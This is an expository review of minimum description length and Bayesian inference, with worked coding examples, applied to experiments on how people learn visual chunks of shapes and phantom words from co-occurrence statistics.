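# Minimum description length and Bayesian learning in people: evidence from finding image parts and learning words, and what it says about machines

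## Description length and Bayesian inference

Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a learner chooses the explanation that gives the shortest total description of the data, including the description of the explanation itself. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978. Bayesian inference is based on revising degrees of belief in the light of evidence, but it often leads to the same choices. Psychologists have used both to explain how people learn things they are not explicitly taught, such as which shapes in a picture form one object or which things a new word applies to. Machine learning researchers use the same mathematics to build and analyse learning systems.

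Both approaches address what philosophers call the problem of induction, which is that any finite body of evidence fits infinitely many patterns. Chater and Vitányi's *Simplicity* (2003) gives several examples. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. A row of alternating black and white squares could continue in any way. A handful of English sentences fits infinitely many grammars, including one that permits every string of words and one that permits only the sentences heard so far. Further evidence rules out some patterns, but infinitely many remain. A learner who treated all the remaining patterns alike could predict nothing, because for every prediction some remaining pattern implies the opposite. Any learner, whether a child or a computer program, therefore needs a preference among patterns that fit equally well. This preference is usually called inductive bias in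 machine learning.

### Two-part codes

In the oldest form of MDL the learner describes the data in two steps, first stating a hypothesis H and then stating the data D with the help of that hypothesis. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to state the data once the hypothesis is in place.

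Peter Grünwald illustrates the trade-off with curve fitting in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004). For any n points with different horizontal positions, some polynomial of degree n − 1 or less passes exactly through all of them. It leaves no errors to record, but it can need as many as n coefficients. A straight line needs only two coefficients but may leave large errors. The total description is usually shortest for a fairly simple curve with small errors. The exact curve also tends to predict new points badly, because it fits the random variation in the sample.

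The same trade-off applies to grammar. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, consider a child who hears "He's taller than she is" but never "He is taller than she's". A grammar that allows the contraction everywhere is short. A grammar that restricts it is longer, but it reserves no code words for sentences that never come, so each sentence the child does hear takes fewer bits. Given enough sentences, the saving exceeds the cost of stating the restriction, and the child can drop the over-general rule without anyone's correction. (The size principle, which matters later for word learning, rests on similar reasoning.)

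### From code lengths to probabilities

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s, called a code word, to each possible message. If a sender wants to run messages together without commas, no code word may be the beginning of another. For three messages, the words 0, 10 and 11 satisfy this condition, but 0, 10 and 01 do not, because 01 begins with 0. The condition limits how many words can be short. For example, a code that uses the word 0 has to start all its other words with 1. The Kraft inequality states the limit exactly. If L(z) is the length of the word for message z, then the sum of 2^−L(z) over all messages is at most 1.

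Numbers that sum to at most 1 can serve as probabilities, and the correspondence runs in both directions. Every probability distribution P has a matching code with lengths

L(z) = −log₂ P(z)

apart from rounding up to whole bits. A message with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and a message with probability 1/8 takes 3. If the messages really do come from P, no other code gives a shorter average length.

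Bayes' rule can now take the form of a statement about lengths. The rule is

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H), the prior, is how probable the hypothesis is before the data. P(D|H), the likelihood, is how probable the hypothesis makes the data, and P(H|D), the posterior, is how probable the hypothesis is afterwards. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ P(H|D) = −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D|H) + log₂ P(D)

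The first term on the right is L(H) and the second is L(D|H). The third is the same for every hypothesis, so the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability is also the one with the shortest two-part description. Setting P(H) = 2^−L(H) gives a simplicity prior, in which each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior probability.

### A worked example

Suppose a learner watches a series of scenes, and two shapes, A and B, appear together in half of them and never appear apart. Under one hypothesis, the shapes appear independently, each with probability 1/2, so the learner needs one bit per shape, or 2 bits a scene, to record them. Under the other, the pair is a chunk, a group of elements that a learner stores and recognises as one unit. One bit a scene then covers both shapes, but the learner first has to state which shapes form the chunk. If there are twelve shapes, they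 form 66 possible pairs, so picking out one pair takes about 6 bits. After n scenes, the total is 2n bits under the first hypothesis and about n + 6 bits under the second.

| Scenes | Separate shapes (bits) | Chunk (bits) | Odds, chunk to separate | Posterior probability of the chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 16 | 14 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
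| 10 | 20 | 16 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The odds come from Bayes' rule, with these two hypotheses as the only candidates. The chunk's 6 extra bits correspond to prior odds of 64 to 1 against it. Each scene has probability 1/4 if the shapes are separate and 1/2 if they form a chunk, so each scene doubles the odds in the chunk's favour. After six scenes the odds are even, and from the seventh on the chunk both gives the shorter description and is the more probable hypothesis.

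A strict chunk hypothesis gives probability zero to a scene with A alone, so a single such scene would refute it. A looser version might allow A alone in 1% of scenes and B alone in another 1%. An ordinary scene, with both A and B or neither, then takes about 1.03 bits, nearly one bit less than the 2 bits needed to code A and B separately. A scene with A alone takes 6.6 bits, so one exception cancels the saving from almost five ordinary scenes. A stray counterexample therefore delays this kind of learner's discovery of a chunk but doesn't prevent it.

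### The marginal likelihood

The 6 bits in the example are an explicit penalty for complexity that comes from the prior. Bayesian inference has a second penalty, which applies when the competing hypotheses are models with adjustable parameters, even if the prior favours neither.

Suppose a shape appears in six of ten scenes. A rigid model fixes its rate of appearance at one half, while a flexible model allows any rate from 0 to 1 and treats all rates as equally probable beforehand. The rigid model gives this particular sequence of appearances and absences a probability of 1 in 1,024. The flexible model gives it about 1 in 837 at the best-fitting rate, 0.6. But because the rate wasn't known in advance, a fair comparison averages the probability over all the rates the flexible model allows, which gives only 1 in 2,310. The data therefore favor the rigid model by more than two to one, although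 its best fit is worse. If the shape had appeared in nine of the ten scenes, the average would have been 1 in 110, and the data would have favored the flexible model by about nine to one.

This average is the marginal likelihood. For a model M with parameters θ it is

P(D|M) = ∫ P(D|θ, M) P(θ|M) dθ

The penalty arises because the probabilities a model gives to all possible data sets must sum to 1. A model that spreads its probability over many outcomes can give only a little to each. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) shows three models side by side. The first concentrates its probability on a narrow range that misses the observed data, and the second spreads it thinly over nearly all possible data sets. The third has intermediate flexibility and gives the observed data the highest probability.

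*Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) isolates the penalty by writing the marginal likelihood as the likelihood at the best fit multiplied by an Occam factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the prior over parameters spreads beyond the settings that fit the data. In the ten-scene case, the flexible model's Occam factor is 837/2,310, or about 0.36. Any prior preference for one whole model over another is a separate factor that multiplies the marginal likelihood.

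*Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) gives the example of a number sequence that starts at −1 and rises by 4 each time. A simple description of it needs only a starting number and a step. If both can be any whole number from −50 to 50, there are 101², or 10,201, possible settings and exactly one produces the sequence, so the marginal likelihood is 1 in 10,201. A more elaborate formula with fractional coefficients can also reproduce the sequence perfectly, but its marginal likelihood is far lower because it has vastly more possible settings and only one or very few of them work.

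Counting parameters is a poor substitute for this calculation. The psychologist C. Randy Gallistel (*The Minimum Description Length Principle*, 2016) drew samples of ten numbers from an exponential distribution, which has one free parameter, and fitted two distributions with two parameters each to them. The Weibull distribution fitted better than the exponential on every sample, and the normal distribution did so on 98% of them. The Weibull also fitted better than the normal on almost half of the samples drawn from a normal distribution, so the two are not equally flexible even though they have the same number of parameters. Grünwald reports a similar case with Fechner's law and Stevens' law, which both relate physical intensity to felt intensity and have two free parameters each. Stevens' law gave the closer fit 67% of the time on small samples generated from Fechner's law.

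David MacKay brought this automatic form of Occam's razor into the study of neural networks in the early 1990s. *It's all in your head* (2026), which traces the history, treats the automatic razor's existence as settled and asks whether statisticians should add a "manual" one, an explicit penalty for complexity. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) shows that the model the automatic razor favours, the one with the higher marginal likelihood, can generalise worse to new data. The marginal likelihood measures how well a model predicted the data from its prior, before any learning, so a model with a very diffuse prior scores badly even if a little data would be enough to correct that prior.

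### Where MDL and Bayes differ

The match between short descriptions and probable hypotheses holds when the learner picks a single hypothesis. A full Bayesian keeps all the hypotheses and weights each by its posterior probability. Vitányi and Li (2000), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, show the difference with a coin whose chance of heads is either 1/3, with probability 2/3, or 2/3, with probability 1/3. The more probable hypothesis gives a 1/3 chance of heads, while the weighted average of both gives 4/9, which is the better prediction.

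In the two-shape example, suppose the learner sees A with the rest of the scene hidden and has to estimate the probability that B is there. Someone who commits to the shorter description would say 50% up to the sixth scene and 100% after it. Someone who averages over both descriptions would say 60% after four scenes, 75% after six and 90% after eight. Experiments could in principle distinguish the two learners, since the first one's answers would jump and the second one's would rise gradually. However, averaging the answers of many people who jump at different moments also produces a smooth curve.

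Averaging also has an advantage in code length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) gives a short proof that a code based on the Bayesian average is never longer than the best two-part code, up to a constant. The average is a sum of non-negative terms, and the best two-part code uses only the largest of them. At the six-scene tie the two terms are equal, so the averaging code is exactly one bit shorter. The difference shrinks toward zero as one hypothesis comes to dominate.

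Modern MDL departs from Bayes in another way. A weakness of the two-part code is that L(H) depends on how the learner chooses to encode hypotheses, so a hypothesis that is long in one code may be short in another. Refined MDL avoids this choice by giving each model a single code for the data. Rissanen favoured the normalised maximum likelihood code, which is based on the probability of each possible data set under the hypothesis in the model that fits it best, divided by the sum of these probabilities over all possible data sets. The logarithm of that sum measures the model's complexity. This code minimises the worst-case excess in code length over the best hypothesis chosen with hindsight.

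Such a code need not correspond to any prior. Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014), in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, give a tiny example with three possible outcomes and three hypotheses. The hypotheses assign the outcomes these probabilities:

- 1/2, 1/2 and 0
- 0, 1/2 and 1/2
- 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7

For each outcome, the best-fitting hypothesis gives a probability of 1/2. These three values sum to 3/2, so dividing each by the sum gives every outcome 1/3. But all three hypotheses give the middle outcome at least 3/7, so averaging them under any ordinary prior can't give it 1/3. The only weights that give every outcome 1/3 are −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3, and a negative weight makes no sense as a degree of belief.

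Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, explain that for a wide class of well-behaved models, the normalised code and a Bayesian marginal likelihood with a suitable prior become practically indistinguishable as the sample grows. In both, each additional parameter adds about ½ log₂ n bits to the description of n observations, or 3.3 bits for a hundred observations and 6.6 for ten thousand. The number of bits a better model saves grows in proportion to n, so a richer model that captures real structure eventually gives the shorter description.

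Bayesians and users of MDL also interpret the weights they give to models differently. A Bayesian who gives a simple model a high prior thinks it is likely to be true, or at least that acting as if it were true will give the best predictions. According to Grünwald and Roos, a user of MDL may give the same model the same weight only in the hope that it will predict well from little data, while expecting a richer model to predict better later. Grünwald calls the preference for simplicity a strategy that can be clever or stupid, not a claim about how the world works. People could therefore favour simple explanations without believing, even tacitly, that the world is simple.

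### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

All these lengths depend on the language used to write the descriptions. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed using a general-purpose programming language, the most general choice available. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts.

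Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. Short programs are so few that at most one sequence in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order. A code suited to that ratio takes about 0.72 bits per digit, or about 7,200 bits in all.

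The measure depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant, however long the data are, because one can write a fixed-length interpreter for either language in the other. Solomonoff used the measure to define a universal prior, which gives each data sequence the probability that a computer running a randomly typed program would output it. Random typing is far more likely to produce a particular short program than a particular long one, so sequences with short programs get most of the probability.

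The theory is hard to apply directly for two reasons. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every sequence, and the constant, which is harmless when data are unlimited, can determine which description is shortest when data are few. Suppose a second language has no convenient way to refer to a pair of shapes, so that stating the chunk in the earlier example takes 60 bits instead of 6. The chunk eventually gives the shorter description in both languages, but the tie moves from the sixth scene to the sixtieth. After thirty scenes, a learner using the first language should see a chunk, while a learner using the second should see two separate shapes. Hsu and colleagues accept that the choice of representation is crucial to making learning feasible in practice, although the theorem is enough for their proofs that language is learnable in principle. Practical MDL avoids the problem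 of uncomputability by using a restricted language, such as polynomials for curves, and so builds assumptions about the subject matter into the code.

Description length can also disagree with Bayes when it is measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row. A fair coin would produce that sequence with probability 2^−1000, so Bayes' rule all but eliminates the fair-coin hypothesis. But a short program can print a thousand heads whatever hypothesis it starts from, so a learner who measures both the hypothesis and the data given the hypothesis by their shortest programs has no strong reason to reject the fair coin. Vitányi and Li show that the two methods agree when the hypotheses look like typical draws from the prior and the data look typical of each hypothesis under consideration, but a thousand heads is not typical of a fair coin.

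### Simplicity and likelihood in psychology

Psychologists argued about simplicity long before they had these tools. In the 1880s the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach proposed that the mind does, and should, prefer economical descriptions of experience. The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century held that people see the simplest organisation a picture allows, and in 1953 Julian Hochberg and Edward McAlister tried to measure this simplicity by counting the information needed to specify a figure. The rival likelihood principle, which goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, held that people see whatever arrangement of objects most probably caused the image. The two views were still in dispute in 1988, when Emanuel Leeuwenberg and Frans Boselie published *Against the Likelihood Principle in Visual Form Perception*.

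Chater argued in 1996, in *Reconciling Simplicity and Likelihood Principles in Perceptual Organization*, that the two sides had been defending equivalent positions. Every code defines a probability distribution and vice versa, so the simplest interpretation under a code is the most probable one under the matching prior. In an example from Chater and Vitányi's later article, a small ellipse in a drawing could be an ellipse seen face-on or a much longer ellipse seen at a steep slant, and people see the first. The steep slant takes more bits to describe because a small change in the viewing angle would spoil the match with the image, so the angle must be stated more precisely. The slanted interpretation is less probable for the same reason, since few viewing angles would produce that image from the longer ellipse. An equivalence this broad may leave the simplicity principle with no content of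 its own, depending on which codes a theorist allows.

By 2003 Chater and Vitányi were proposing that simplicity might unify much of cognitive science, from early vision to language learning and scientific reasoning. Their evidence is broad, but much of it is indirect. The length of the shortest formula for a logical category closely predicts how quickly people learn it. Patterns with more structure are easier to remember and look less random. Chater and Vitányi consider these findings consistent with the principle, but name two obstacles to a sharper test. The predictions depend on how the mind represents its input, which is disputed, and people may prefer the simplest pattern they can find without finding the simplest one that exists. Chater and Vitányi therefore conclude only that simplicity is worth pursuing as a "potentially important unifying principle".

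The second obstacle matters less if we ask only what a learner is trying to achieve. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished the computational level of explanation, which describes the problem a learner solves and its best solution, from the steps the learner uses to solve it and the physical machinery that carries them out. Most Bayesian and MDL models of human learning belong to the computational level. Such a model can predict that, after enough scenes, a person will treat A and B as one object. It need not assume that the person computes logarithms or compares hypotheses one at a time. Comparing every hypothesis would often be infeasible anyway. Twelve shapes can be divided into groups in 4,213,597 ways, so any learner who comes close to the best answer must be using some shortcut, which a computational-level model does not specify.

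## Learning which shapes belong together in a scene

People can learn which shapes form a group just by watching scenes, much like the learner in the earlier two-shape example. Fiser and Aslin (2001), in *Unsupervised Statistical Learning of Higher-Order Spatial Structures from Visual Scenes*, showed adults arrangements of unfamiliar black shapes and asked them only to watch. Each shape had a fixed partner, and people came to recognise the pairs without being told about them. Psychologists call this visual statistical learning.

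A result like this leaves open whether people store each pair as a unit or only have a sense of how often any two shapes go together. Orbán, Fiser, Aslin and Lengyel tested these two possibilities in *Bayesian learning of visual chunks by human observers* (2008) by comparing people's choices with those of two models. The Bayesian chunk learner infers which hidden chunks best explain a set of scenes. The associative learner tracks how often each shape and each pair of shapes appears, but does not represent chunks.

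### The basic experiment

The basic experiment uses twelve shapes in six pairs, two of them horizontal, two vertical and two diagonal. Every scene contains one pair of each orientation on a 3 × 3 grid. The pairs touch one another, so no gap or outline shows where one ends and the next begins. People see 144 scenes in about seven minutes, each for two seconds with a one-second pause between scenes. They then see two small arrangements, one after the other, and say which is more familiar. One is a true pair and the other combines shapes from different pairs. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time.

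Each experiment in the series had 20 to 32 participants. Garber and Fiser (2026), in *Spatio-temporal visual statistical learning in context*, repeated the basic experiment online with 20 people. They excluded two who could describe the pairs afterwards, because they wanted to study learning without awareness. The other 18 scored 56.5%, or about 20 right answers in 36 trials. In a moving version of the task, 70 people scored 56.7%. A few minutes of watching produces real but slight learning.

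People could succeed at the basic task just by remembering which shapes often appeared together. Two shapes from the same pair appear together in half of the scenes, and two shapes from different pairs do so in a quarter at most. A second experiment removed this cue by showing some pairs twice as often as others, so that certain mixtures of shapes from the frequent pairs occurred exactly as often as the rare pairs. The shapes in a rare pair still predicted each other better, because they always appeared together, while each shape in a mixture appeared with the other only half the time. People still found the rare pairs more familiar than the mixtures.

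Honeybees seem to learn differently. *Structuring the World* (Tabas, Fiser and colleagues, 2026) reports that bees trained on the same kind of display learned how often single shapes appeared and then how often pairs did. They showed no sign of learning how well one shape predicts another.

### How the Bayesian chunk learner works

*Bayesian model learning in human visual perception* (Orbán, Fiser and colleagues, 2005) describes an early version of the chunk learner that uses only which shapes are present, not where they are. The 2008 version adds their positions, but the reasoning is the same.

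The model starts from a guess about how scenes arise. There is an inventory of chunks, and in each scene every chunk is either present or absent, independently of the others. The learner sees only the shapes. The probability that shape j appears is

P(shape j appears) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_j + Σ w_ij x_i)))

where x_i is 1 if chunk i is present and 0 if it is absent, w_ij is the strength of the link from chunk i to shape j, and b_j sets how often the shape turns up by itself. The model fixes b_j at −6 and expects links of about 12. With those values, a shape whose chunk is absent appears in about one scene in 400, and a shape whose chunk is present fails to appear equally rarely.

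Given a combination of chunks, the probability of a scene is the product of the probabilities for its shapes, both present and missing. The learner can't see which chunks are present, so the model sums this product over all possible combinations, weighting each by its probability. Multiplying the sums for all the scenes gives the probability of the whole series, given one inventory and one set of link strengths and chunk frequencies.

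Averaging over the possible strengths and frequencies then gives the marginal likelihood of the inventory, which penalises needless chunks and links as the previous section described. The 2005 version also has a prior that explicitly favours inventories with few chunks and links, but this prior matters less as the number of scenes grows. A computer program samples the inventories instead of comparing them all, visiting each roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

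In a trial run, Orbán and colleagues gave this model eight shapes in three groups, of five, two and one. At first it favoured inventories that were too simple. Within about ten scenes it had settled on the right level of complexity, and after thirty the most probable inventory had three chunks that matched the three groups. It did not add more chunks after further scenes of the same kind. When the scenes came from four pairs instead, it settled on a larger inventory.

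The last step turns this knowledge into a choice between two test arrangements, Y and Z. The model works out how probable each one is as a complete scene, averaging over inventories, and chooses Y with probability

P(Y) / (P(Y) + P(Z))

Each bit by which Y's description is shorter than Z's doubles the odds of choosing Y. A perfect learner would always pick the more probable arrangement, but Orbán and colleagues use this probabilistic rule to represent all the sources of error in human perception and memory.

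### Pairs inside larger groups

The two model learners begin to differ when the hidden groups have more than two members. In one experiment, twelve shapes formed four triplets, and people saw 112 scenes twice each. Afterwards they recognised the triplets but could not distinguish pairs of neighbouring shapes within a triplet from pairs of shapes taken from different triplets. They seemed to have learned the triplets without learning the pairs inside them.

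Description length may explain this. Each scene contains two of the four triplets, so there are six possible combinations. Ignoring positions, specifying the combination takes 2.6 bits, while specifying which six of the twelve shapes are present without any knowledge of the groups takes 9.9 bits. Once the triplets are in the inventory, adding the pairs inside them would lengthen the inventory without shortening the description of any scene.

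People might just find pairs harder to recognise than triplets, so another experiment used two groups of four and two separate pairs. Every scene contained one group of four and one pair. People recognised the groups of four and the separate pairs, but not the pairs embedded in the groups of four. This difference is hard to explain with a purely pairwise account, because both kinds of pair appear in half of the scenes and their two shapes always appear together. Fiser and Aslin (2005), in *Encoding multielement scenes*, call the poor memory for embedded parts the embeddedness constraint. They suggest that it keeps learning manageable, because a learner who stored every part of every group would soon have too much to store.

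The chunk learner also chooses at random between embedded pairs and mixtures. Its links from a triplet to the three shapes become so strong that it assigns almost no probability to a triplet appearing with a shape missing. It therefore treats a pair shown alone as two unrelated shapes, and it assigns the same low probability to any two unrelated shapes.

This match depends partly on how the model treats the test. The model computes the probability that a scene would contain these two shapes and nothing else. If it instead computed the probability that a scene would contain both shapes, with or without others, it would rate an embedded pair as far more familiar than a mixture, because the triplet supplies both shapes at once. Orbán and colleagues considered this second method and cite the results with embedded pairs as a reason against it. Bayesian chunk learning therefore predicts chance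 performance on embedded pairs only when combined with an assumption about what people take "familiar" to mean. Orbán and colleagues chose that assumption partly on the basis of the same data.

The 2005 model's results differed from people's in one respect in the experiment with rare and frequent pairs. People were better at distinguishing shapes in frequent pairs from shapes in rare pairs than at distinguishing rare pairs from mixtures, while the model was better at the second task. Orbán and colleagues suggest that the clear gaps between the shapes encourage people to process them one at a time, which the model doesn't account for.

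The 2008 paper compared both models with people's scores on twelve tests from the earlier experiments. The chunk learner's predictions correlated with the scores at r = 0.88 and the associative learner's at r = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Twelve tests are too few for that difference to establish which model better describes how people learn. In most of the tests, some pairs of shapes occurred together more often than others, so an associative learner could also do well.

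### An experiment with balanced pairs

The decisive experiment therefore made pairwise information useless. It used two groups of four shapes, ABCD and EFGH. The first group appeared only as triplets, with each of the four possible triplets in 1/6 of the scenes. The second group appeared either as all four shapes together, in 1/3 of the scenes, or as a single shape, with each shape appearing this way in 1/6 of the scenes.

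| Shapes present together | Triplet group (A, B, C, D) | Quadruple group (E, F, G, H) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one shape | 3 × 1/6 = 1/2 | 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 |
| Any two shapes | 2 × 1/6 = 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Any three shapes | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| All four shapes | Never | 1/3 |

Each shape belongs to three of the four triplets and each pair belongs to two, so the first two rows are equal. An associative learner that uses only those two rows can't tell the groups apart.

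The critical test compares a true triplet, such as ABC, with a false one, such as EFG, which is the quadruple with one shape missing. The associative learner would choose each equally often, but people chose the true triplets well above chance.

Counting triplets instead of pairs would not explain this choice. E, F and G appeared together in 1/3 of the scenes, twice as often as A, B and C. They also predicted one another better. G was present whenever E and F were, while C accompanied A and B only half the time. A learner who relied on either frequency or predictability would have preferred the false triplet, EFG. ABC's advantage was that it had appeared as a complete group, while E, F and G had never appeared together without H.

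The experiment also shows how many bits a learner can save by storing whole groups. If each of the four shapes in a group has its own code, recording which of them are present takes 4 bits a scene. A code based on the frequencies of single shapes and pairs reduces this to about 3.6 bits. A code with a word for each complete group, each single shape that appears alone and the absence of all four needs only 2.25 bits on average. The figures are the same for both groups.

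Across all the tests in the new experiment, the chunk learner's predictions correlated with people's scores at 0.92 and the associative learner's at −0.23. There were only a few tests, so the exact size of these correlations means little. People's choices between true and false triplets are stronger evidence, because the two models make clearly different predictions about them.

The result counts against the associative learner, but it does not show that people compare inventories in a Bayesian way, because other models form chunks by much simpler means. Pierre Perruchet and Annie Vinter designed one of them, PARSER, for streams of syllables. *Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off* (2023) explains that PARSER cuts the stream into pieces of random size and gives each piece a weight. The weight rises whenever the piece recurs and decays in between, so genuine units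 outlast accidental pieces. Another model, TRACX, is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input by adjusting its connections according to its errors.

Some evidence supports PARSER. *Chunking or not chunking?* (2012) describes an experiment in which Giroux and Rey played adults an artificial language for two or ten minutes. After ten minutes, but not after two, people recognised its words better than sequences that straddled two words. Recognition of the straddling sequences did not improve with longer listening. PARSER predicts both results, while a neural network trained to predict the next syllable does not.

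A model like this, adapted to scenes, might well store ABC and EFGH as units and rate EFG as less familiar. To distinguish it from the Bayesian chunk learner, an experiment would have to use scenes from which the two models learn different chunks, or measure how quickly the chunks form.

### Triplets that nobody has seen

Ansgar Endress has long argued that statistical learning produces links between pairs of items rather than memories of whole units. His main evidence comes from "phantom words", sequences that never occur but whose neighbouring elements often occur together. In *What exactly is learned in visual statistical learning?*, Siegelman, Bogaerts and colleagues (2019) explain the original design. People hear a stream made of the units ABC, DBE, AFG, HFJ, HIE and DIJ. They never hear ABE, but its transitions are as common as those inside a real unit. A learner who stored the units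 should prefer ABC to ABE, while one who stored only links between neighbours should find them equally familiar.

The results of such experiments conflict. Of three large studies that Siegelman and colleagues review, one supported pairwise links, one supported whole units and one gave a mixture of both. Two of the studies even used some of the same stimuli.

All this work presented items one after another, so Endress (2025), in *Transitional probabilities outweigh frequency of occurrence in statistical learning*, tried the same idea with scenes. He built twelve "words" of three shapes each. Two phantom words, ABC and DEF, gave rise to the following six, and two more phantom words gave rise to the other six in the same way:

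- ABI, GBC and AHC
- DEI, GEF and DHF

Each of the 288 scenes contained two words, one horizontal and one vertical. Each word appeared 48 times, and the phantom words never appeared. The test also used part-words, which were combinations of shapes from two different words that people had seen together.

The 161 participants had seen the words dozens of times and had also seen the part-words, but the phantom words were triplets they had never seen. They chose words over part-words 60.1% of the time and phantom words over part-words 58.3% of the time. When choosing between a word and a phantom word, they picked the word 48.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing, even though the sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a small preference.

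This is the strongest recent evidence against stored chunks in scenes, and it is hard to reconcile with the balanced experiment of 2008. In both experiments the true triplets appeared in 1/6 of the scenes and pairwise information did not help, yet people chose the true triplets in the 2008 experiment and guessed in Endress's. One possible reason is that Endress's words could be horizontal or vertical while the shapes inside them stayed upright, so any fixed arrangement appeared in only 1/12 of the scenes. Endress replies that seeing each arrangement 24 times gave people ample opportunity to memorise it. His participants also had eighteen shapes to learn and, with a score of 60%, did not learn much about them.

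Endress also looked at the 108 participants who had chosen words over part-words more than half the time. They chose words over part-words 69% of the time, and phantom words over part-words 61% of the time. He concludes that people may have some limited memory for what they actually saw. But selecting participants for high scores on the first comparison inflates the 69% figure, and the difference was not significant in the full sample.

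The phantom-word result is less of a problem for compression in general than for the idea that people store exactly the units they saw. Each of the first six words is ABC or DEF with either the first shape replaced by G, the second by H or the third by I. Listing the six words takes eighteen shape names, while listing the two starting triplets and three replacements takes nine. Picking out one of the six takes log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, either way. A learner looking for the shortest description could therefore store the phantom word ABC as a basic unit and so find it familiar. The Bayesian chunk learner cannot state a rule about replacements, and Endress did not run that model on his scenes, so its prediction for them is unknown.

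Endress also objects to the evidence from embedded pairs. The advantage of wholes over parts appears in some experiments and not in others, and he thinks attention may contribute to it. It can also arise in a Hebbian model, which strengthens the link between any two items that are active together and stores no units. A triplet contains three such links and a pair only one, so triplets should be easier to recognise. The number of links explains less well any differences between separate and embedded pairs, which have one link each, or between the true and false triplets of the balanced experiment, which have three each.

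### Differences between people

Conflicting results could also arise because people learn in different ways. Siegelman and colleagues analysed 73 students who watched shapes appear one at a time and pressed a key to see the next one. The shapes came in groups of four, always in the same order, so the last three shapes in a group were predictable. The students took about 960 milliseconds to move on from the first shape and about 880 milliseconds from each of the others.

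Siegelman and colleagues fitted two models to each student's response times. In the pairwise model, a student can learn the step from the first shape to the second without learning the step from the second to the third, and each learned step makes the next response faster. In the whole-group model, a student learns all of a group or none of it, and after learning it responds equally fast to its last three shapes. The pairwise model was at least twice as probable for 42% of the students, and the whole-group model was at least twice as probable for 34%. The results for the rest were unclear. These differences emerged only in the second half of the session and then stayed stable.

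Nearly all the clear whole-group learners had perfect or almost perfect scores on the final recognition test, but so did some of the pairwise learners, so a recognition score alone can't show which kind of learner someone is. If the same mixture exists among people who watch scenes, the average of a small group could favour either account depending on who took part. However, Siegelman's students knew that some shapes tended to follow others and were told to look for these patterns, while the people in the scene experiments had no such hint.

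Pairwise accounts have also become more sophisticated. Nazlı and de Lange (2026), in *What type of relationship is learned during visual statistical learning?*, showed people sequences of objects and measured how much faster they responded to expected ones. The best predictor combined the probability of the second object given the first with the probability of the first given the second. A measure like this would explain why people in the scene experiments preferred rare true pairs to equally common mixtures, since both probabilities are 1 for the true pair and 1/2 for the mixture. It would not explain the balanced experiment, where both probabilities are 2/3 for every pair within either group.

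### Do learned chunks work like objects?

Most of this evidence comes from familiarity judgements. If people store chunks as units, the chunks should also affect how they see and act. Lengyel, Nagy and Fiser (2021), in *Statistically defined visual chunks engage object-based attention*, tested this with two effects known from ordinary objects. People detect two features more accurately when both are on the same object. When a cue draws attention to one part of an object, people also respond faster to a target elsewhere on that object than to an equally distant target on another object.

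In the first experiment, people watched scenes made of hidden pairs of shapes and then searched for letters printed on the shapes. They made fewer errors when two target letters fell on the same pair than when they fell on different pairs. The effect was large in the first block of searches (0.81 standard deviations) and then disappeared, probably because people had become too good at the task to make many errors. Repeating the experiment with 30 new people gave a smaller effect (0.50). With real outlined objects, the effect was 1.49.

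The second experiment used the cueing task with 90 people. They responded faster to a target on the cued pair than to one on the other pair, but the effect was only about a quarter as large as with outlined objects (0.27 standard deviations against 1.01). People who recognised the pairs better in a later familiarity test tended to show a larger effect (correlation 0.45), though Lengyel and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation can't prove that learning the pairs caused the change in attention. In the first version of the letter search, people as a group did no better than chance on the familiarity test, but those who scored higher showed a larger search effect. Fiser and Lengyel also worked on *Unimodal statistical learning produces multimodal object-like representations* (2019), which reports that pairs learned by sight carry over to touch.

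These experiments show that people learn more than a vague sense of familiarity. However, they do little to distinguish chunks from associations, because all the chunks were pairs, and a strong association between two shapes could also guide attention from one to the other. A better test would use the triplets and quadruples of the balanced experiment and measure whether attention spreads more easily within ABC than within EFG.

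### Evidence other than co-occurrence

The Bayesian chunk learner uses only evidence about which shapes appear together, but people also use other cues. Glicksohn and Cohen (2011), in *The role of Gestalt grouping principles in visual statistical learning*, confirmed that people can learn triplets without learning the pairs inside them. When the researchers added perceptual cues that grouped the two shapes of an embedded pair, people learned those same pairs. A Bayesian model could accommodate this by treating perceptual grouping as further evidence about where chunks begin and end. The embeddedness constraint would then hold only when such cues are absent, which is rare outside the laboratory.

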